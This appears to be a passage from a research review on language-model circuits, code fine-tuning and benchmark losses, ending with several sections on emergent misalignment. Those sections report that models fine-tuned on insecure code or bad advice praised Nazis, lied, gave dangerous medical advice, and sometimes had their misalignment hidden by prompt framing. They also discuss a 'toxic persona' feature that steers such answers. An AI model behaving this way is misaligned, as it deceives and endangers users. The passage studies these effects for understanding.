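Even small edits to an English prompt can change the circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including 17 for entity binding in box sentences. The binding variants changed the number of boxes, the position of the queried box, the punctuation, or the labels (colours instead of letters). For each pair of variants that differed in one respect, they ran each variant's circuit on the other variant and compared it with the other variant's own circuit.

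| | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Entity binding, 101 pairs | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Median overlap, all pairs | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The count of failures overstates how badly the circuits did. A transfer counted as a failure if it fell short by more than resampling the test prompts could explain, and the median margin was only 5.6 points of faithfulness. A circuit could therefore fail and still reproduce most of the model's performance. The pairs are also far from independent, since 98 of the 136 compare either list lengths or the position of the box being asked about. Some losses were still large, as in Qwen2.5-7B, where the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the last box.

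Overlap barely distinguished pairs that transferred both ways from pairs that transferred only one way. Their median overlaps were 0.54 and 0.55, respectively.

A prose circuit that failed on Python could therefore have failed because the Python list was longer or because the question was about a different position. The English and Python prompts would have to match in both respects, and a second English variant would show how much loss to expect when the format stays the same. Testing transfer in one direction isn't enough, since most pairs transferred only one way. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

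Their experiment with mixed data shows that a single circuit traced on English and Python prompts together could be faithful to both without being shared. They mixed sums with box sentences in equal parts and traced one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, but the circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the one for sums and 55% only in the one for boxes. The mixed circuit had therefore combined two mechanisms, neither of which worked on the other task. With a cruder discovery method, the mixed circuit worked on sums but not boxes, so this combination doesn't always happen.

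### Heads chosen by where they attend

Overlap scores also depend on identifying the right heads for each circuit. Choosing heads by their attention patterns takes little compute, and both North and colleagues and Zhao and Du started that way when they looked for heads that link a variable to its type or its definition. In the single-author preprint *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested this approach on three models with about a billion active parameters each (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). Xu ablated the heads chosen by attention pattern as a group and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

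The completion about Mary and John shows the problem. In Pythia, ablating the heads that attended to the right name, as name movers do, raised accuracy by 7 points, while ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82 points. In OLMo, ablating the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 6 points, and the heads attending to the repeated name mattered most. In OLMoE, the name movers mattered most.

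Xu's "variable binding" task uses English sentences ("Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in") and contains no program variables. In OLMoE, disabling the previous-token heads caused the most damage on this task too, more than disabling the heads picked for it. Many heads in these models attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text, and Xu found such heads among the top candidates for binding.

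Heads that attend to the previous token are likely to matter for both code and prose, because both depend on word order. These heads would increase the overlap between the binding circuits for code and prose, and ablating them would probably hurt performance on both. Neither result would show that the model links names to values in the same way in both. The MLP layers that Hanna and colleagues found in every circuit pose the same problem.

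### Three stronger tests

Running a circuit found in one format on the other, removing it, or moving its contents gives better evidence than overlap. Researchers have done each of these in some setting, but seldom with code and prose.

| Test | Where researchers have run it | With code and prose |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-format faithfulness | Sums in digits and words, by Kisako and colleagues; versions of English prompts, by Rai and colleagues | In neither study |
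| Ablation measured on both formats | Neurons for different languages, by Kargaran and colleagues | Yes, for general next-token prediction |
| Patching between formats | Images and written lists, by Nikankin and colleagues | Partly: Wu, Yu and colleagues added token vectors to Python prompts |

*Cross-format faithfulness* measures how well a circuit found on English prompts performs when it is run alone on matched Python prompts, and vice versa. Everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a corrupted prompt in the format being tested. The circuit's score is then divided by the score of that format's own circuit. For example, the word circuit in Qwen3-8B reached 0.61 on digits, where the digit circuit reached 0.60, a ratio of about 1. The verb-agreement circuit's ratio was 0.40, which is roughly the ratio to expect from generic parts alone. A ratio near 0.40 for a prose binding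 circuit on Python would therefore be weak evidence of shared binding.

An *ablation* test would remove the prose binding circuit and measure binding in both prose and code, with an unrelated task as a control. Kargaran and colleagues came closest by switching off neurons for English and for each programming language, but they measured general next-token prediction, which doesn't show whether prose and code share a binding circuit. Zhao and Du ablated binding heads but measured the effect only on code.

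Ablation can also miss a mechanism that has a backup. Xu found that ablating Pythia's name movers raised accuracy by 7 points and ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33, but ablating both groups together lowered it by 53. Even if Python binding still worked after one group of heads was ablated, it might depend on that group and another jointly.

*Patching between formats* is the only one of these tests that compares what information the components carry. Feng and Steinhardt moved binding tags only between English tasks, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched only between prompts of the same task. In Wu, Yu and colleagues' `range` experiment, the added vectors came from the model's vocabulary, not from an English sentence.

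A failed patch would not by itself show that the model uses separate circuits for code and prose. When Nikankin and colleagues compared images with written lists, they could swap every part of the circuits except those that read the input. A patch at the tokens of a Python list could therefore fail even if the model answered questions about code and prose in the same way. Experimenters would need to patch the list, the question and the last token separately.

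## What code fine-tuning changes in behaviour on ordinary prose

If code and prose share components, training on code could improve a model's handling of prose, as it did on the box task, or damage it. Checking for damage one circuit at a time would be slow, so researchers have mostly given a code model and its base model the same general tests.

### Llama 2 and Code Llama on general tests

The fullest comparison comes from a competing project. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) introduces a model of the same name that also descends from Llama 2 7B, and compares all three models on the same tests. These are the scores in percent:

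| Test | Task | Llama 2 7B | Code Llama 7B | LLaMA Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 53.1 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | Continue an everyday scene | 78.6 | 60.8 | 77.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 46.9 | 31.1 | 47.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common false beliefs | 38.8 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 74.0 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
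| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems, solved in prose | 14.5 | 5.2 | 17.9 |
| GSM8K-PoT | The same problems, solved by writing a program | 17.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| HumanEval | Short Python tasks | 13.1 | 33.5 | 28.7 |
| MBPP | Short Python tasks | 20.1 | 41.4 | 33.2 |

Code Llama lost between 10 and 18 points on four of the five language tests. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so Code Llama kept less than a third of Llama 2's margin over guessing on that test. On HellaSwag it scored roughly midway between Llama 2 and StarCoder 15B, a model trained from scratch on code that scored 47.9%.

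Lost knowledge is a likelier cause of the fall on WinoGrande than damage to a general binding circuit. Working out what a pronoun refers to is a kind of binding, but WinoGrande also requires everyday knowledge to choose between two possible nouns, and scores on ARC and HellaSwag fell too. Damage to a general binding circuit would also not easily explain why Code Llama 7B was much better than Llama 2 7B at the box task's questions about untouched boxes, which require binding as well.

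The two GSM8K rows use the same English word problems. Code Llama got worse at solving them in prose and better at solving them with a program. It could therefore still read the questions well enough to turn them into Python, and at least part of the loss was in reasoning or calculating in prose.

One reason for caution is that Code Llama's two coding scores match Meta's own figures to the last digit, whereas Llama 2's differ slightly. The researchers may have copied Code Llama's scores from Meta, in which case those scores can't show whether the model ran correctly in the general tests. Code Llama uses different position encodings from Llama 2, and loading it with Llama 2's would lower its scores. An independent rerun would be useful.

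Instruction tuning did not close the gap. Code Llama - Instruct 7B scored 55.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 78.6% for Llama 2's chat version. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the scores were 5.7 and 6.3. Meta had reported in *Code Llama* that its instruction-tuned models preserved Llama 2's general helpfulness. But it measured helpfulness with Llama 2's reward model, which scores answers during training, and advised readers to treat the result with caution.

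### Other code models, and the prose their developers kept

DeepSeek's later models show much less damage. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) compares code models of two sizes with the chat versions of the general models they were built on. The larger code model scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (83.9% against 79.7%), on MMLU (79.2% against 78.1%) and on ARC's harder questions (92.8% against 92.3%), but slightly lower on ARC's easier ones (97.4% against 98.1%). The smaller one, with 16 billion parameters, scored higher on all four, including by 13 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

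Both models in each pair had been instruction-tuned, which could have hidden a loss or produced some of the gain. But Code Llama - Instruct was also instruction-tuned and stayed far behind, so continued training on code does not inevitably cause a large fall on general tests. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference protected DeepSeek's scores.

Reports on other code models give little evidence of change because they omit the base model's scores. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives the 7B model 76.8% on HellaSwag and 72.9% on WinoGrande, but without the matching Qwen2.5 scores, we can't tell whether code training lowered them. Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 7B clearly beat their earlier 6.7B code model on language tests. Because the earlier model wasn't built on a base model, this comparison shows the benefit of starting from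 one, but not how much language ability v1.5 lost through training on code.

Further training can erase a model's old abilities, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers usually protect against it with *rehearsal*, which mixes some of the old kind of data into the new. The 7% of general text in Code Llama's mix comes to about 35 billion tokens, which Meta included to help the model retain its understanding of natural language. Meta also found in early experiments that this text improved scores on MBPP, a coding benchmark. For the instruction-tuned versions, Meta added 6% code and 2% general text. The 20% of general text in CodeGemma's mix is about 100 billion tokens, predominantly English according to *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026). DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 had about 120 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, which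 was only 6% of its mix.

Rehearsal may also preserve coding ability when a code model is trained on other material. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes continuing to train DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 on mathematics, with some code included in the data. The resulting model kept its coding scores and improved on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers credit the code tokens for the preserved coding ability, though confirming that would require a matching run without them.

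Training on 35 billion tokens of prose evidently did not prevent Code Llama 7B's losses. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, may have made them worse. Developers usually lower it when they train a finished model further, but Meta got its best results by keeping Llama 2's original rate, and bigger updates probably overwrite more. The losses on knowledge tests also fit the pretraining experiments, where adding code lowered General Knowledge scores even though the models saw just as much prose.

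### LLaMA Pro: new layers beside frozen ones

LLaMA Pro takes a different approach to forgetting, which is to leave the old weights alone. Its developers split Llama 2 7B's 32 layers into eight groups of four and inserted one new layer after each group, for 40 in all. Each new layer began as a copy of the old layer below it. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into its output y in two steps:

x′ = x + heads(x)

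y = x′ + MLP(x′).

In each new layer, the developers set the final weights of the attention heads and the MLP to zero, so the layer's output equalled its input. The enlarged model therefore initially behaved exactly like Llama 2. They then froze the old layers and trained the eight new ones, about 1 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of Python and mathematics.

LLaMA Pro kept Llama 2's general scores, as the first table shows. It averaged 58.6% on the five language tests, compared with 58.3% for Llama 2 and 46.7% for Code Llama. It also achieved about three quarters of Code Llama's gain on HumanEval and three fifths of its gain on MBPP, using 16% as many training tokens. The method had a similar effect on Mistral 7B. HumanEval rose from 28.7% to 32.9%, MMLU fell from 62.7% to 60.6%, and ARC and WinoGrande rose slightly.

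It would be natural to credit freezing for the 12-point gap between LLaMA Pro and Code Llama, but the two models also differ in their training data, the number of tokens and the changes to position encodings. The researchers did run a matched comparison, on legal text instead of code. They trained Llama 2 7B in several ways and tested each version on the five language tests and on spotting unfair clauses in terms of service:

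| Training method | Average on language tests | Unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Eight new layers, old ones frozen | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| All weights free to change | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| LoRA (small correction to frozen weights) | 58.2 | 65.3 |

With legal text as the training data, freezing beat ordinary training by only 1.7 points on the language tests. The advantage of freezing could be larger for code, because legal text is prose and ordinary training on it may do less harm than training on code. But this result is no reason to think that freezing alone accounts for 12 points.

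Freezing the old layers doesn't isolate them either. The new layers sit between old ones and write to the same residual stream, so every old head above the first new layer receives a changed input, and an old circuit can behave a little differently. Llama 2 with eight new layers trained on law scored 41.7% on MMLU, against 46.9% for the original, although none of the original weights had changed. The developers also compared LLaMA Pro's token choices on general questions with Llama 2's and classed 92.6% as unshifted, 6.8% as marginally shifted and 0.7% as shifted.

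Training in this design could not change the old heads, but the new layers could still use their outputs. Llama 2's binding heads might look up a Python variable with a correction from a new layer, or the new layers might do most of the lookup themselves. Switching off the heads in the eight new layers one at a time would help distinguish these cases. Neither result would show what happens in a model like Code Llama, where training can change every weight.

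### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning on code can also change how a chat model treats people, which tests of knowledge may not detect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on Python requests answered with insecure code, which the users had not requested and the answers did not warn about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

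The fine-tuning set had only 6,000 examples, according to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the strongest effect in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose those questions after seeing the results, because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

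Betley and colleagues' two control datasets help to identify what the models learned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues later added datasets without any code:

| Fine-tuning data | User's request | Answer | Misaligned on ordinary questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | An ordinary coding task | Vulnerable code, no warning | Yes |
| Secure code | The same tasks | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same vulnerable code | No |
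| Bad advice | Questions about health, law, car repair and so on | Wrong advice | Yes, more than with insecure code |

The insecure and educational sets contain identical answers, so the code's syntax cannot explain why only one set caused misbehaviour. The sets differ in what the answers imply about the assistant, because giving flawed code to a student who asked for it is helpful, but slipping it to someone who trusts you is not. The bad-advice results support this explanation, since harmful answers had the same effect without any code.

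Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the educational control were almost never misaligned on the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the same questions were wrapped in a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. With the same wrapping, models fine-tuned on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o models fine-tuned on the educational set reached only 0.3%. The stated good purpose greatly weakened misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 it seems to have partly hidden it.

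The format of the prompt also mattered. The same researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Asking the models to write their answers as a Python string raised the rates to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, the rates under the same instruction were 22.3% and 31.2%. The intent behind the examples seems to determine what kind of behaviour a model learns, and code-like formatting can determine where that behaviour appears.

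The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, with two random seeds each, then had each one complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, scored significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code on both seeds. Three did so on one seed and seven on neither. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment after insecure code in all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B), but all of them were large.

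Schreiber and Goldstein suspect a threshold at around 200 billion parameters. The strong effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct doesn't fit that, unless its extra training on code made it more susceptible. They also found that fine-tuning on secure code caused some loss of alignment, so they measured the difference between the effects of secure and insecure code rather than the change from the original model.

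### The persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied what had changed inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. They trained the autoencoder, which has 2.1 million features, on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer as the model processed text from its pretraining data.

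They then ran GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning on 44 test questions and listed the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it in the fine-tuned models to see whether that prevented them. The strongest of the ten features that stood out, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

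One proposed explanation for why fine-tuning on insecure code changes GPT-4o's behaviour in unrelated conversations is that the model had learned to represent many kinds of character from its pretraining text. On this account, stronger activations for a malicious character make the model more likely to produce the insecure answers in the fine-tuning set, so training strengthens that character. The character then also affects the views the model expresses on subjects other than code.

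By the definitions used here, this is reuse of a representation. The feature responded to pretraining text and could already steer the original model before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. Fine-tuning made the model use it more often. This doesn't establish reuse of a circuit, because nobody has traced the heads and MLP layers that process an insecure-code prompt and strengthen the persona. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that understanding how these features interact may require circuit-level work.

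Some evidence fits their malicious-persona account less well. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a weaker and more unusual pattern of misalignment than fine-tuning on bad advice. Models trained on the code talked more about wanting control or violating privacy and were less likely to give false answers. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to how the code dataset was made. Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task before its alignment dropped significantly. If strengthening a malicious persona were the easiest way to learn the task, one might expect misalignment to appear sooner. However, the persona may strengthen before it affects the answers. When only 5% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning examples were harmful, the toxic feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

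The method itself also favours finding reuse. A dictionary learned from pretraining text describes the fine-tuned model in terms of features that existed before, and has no entry for anything new. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one dictionary from two models at once, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. The relative size of the two directions,

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖),

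is near 0.5 when both models use the feature equally and far from it when the feature belongs mostly to one.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because those effects are small and the dictionary fills up with what the models have in common. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a term to the training loss:

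‖(b − a) − (W_tuned − W_base) z‖².

Here a and b are the activations of the base and tuned models, each W holds one model's feature directions, and z contains only the reserved features. The term rewards the dictionary for predicting what changed. In a check that compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every R lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not create false differences.

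Researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In each case they found one feature that controlled misaligned answers and another that controlled refusals. Adding the misalignment direction to the original model made it misaligned too, and the researchers take this to mean that the capability was already there but inactive.

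This is a stronger test than the OpenAI one, because the method could have found something that only the tuned model used. It shows that the original model's later layers respond to the direction when someone adds it, but not that the original model ever produces the direction by itself. Subtracting the direction from the tuned models worked less well than adding it to the originals, so part of the change probably lies elsewhere. None of these models were trained on code, so the evidence about insecure code comes mainly from GPT-4o.

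### From 6,000 examples to 500 billion tokens

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished assistant on a small set of answers that all had the same fault, whereas Meta made Code Llama by training a model with no assistant role on hundreds of billions of tokens of code written for many purposes. Public repositories also contain vulnerable code, but not in the form of an assistant quietly giving it to a trusting user. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers, some secure and some insecure, it became mildly misaligned only once 75% of them were insecure. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on 120 secure answers cut its misalignment to 0.1%. Emergent misalignment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary code makes a model malicious.

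Their account of the persona feature may also depend on the fine-tuning being short. They expected GPT-4o's representations to stay broadly the same, which makes a dictionary trained before fine-tuning usable afterwards, and they suggest that longer training may need crosscoders instead. Llama 2 and Code Llama would be a harder and more useful test of crosscoders than any model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.

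A model that keeps its general scores may still have changed a good deal. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was then about the same as the original model's, and 0.1% of its answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the model not trained on insecure code. The difference is small, but neither standard test revealed it. The scores of LLaMA Pro and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 are likewise weak evidence about circuits, since a model can reach the same answer through different internal computations.
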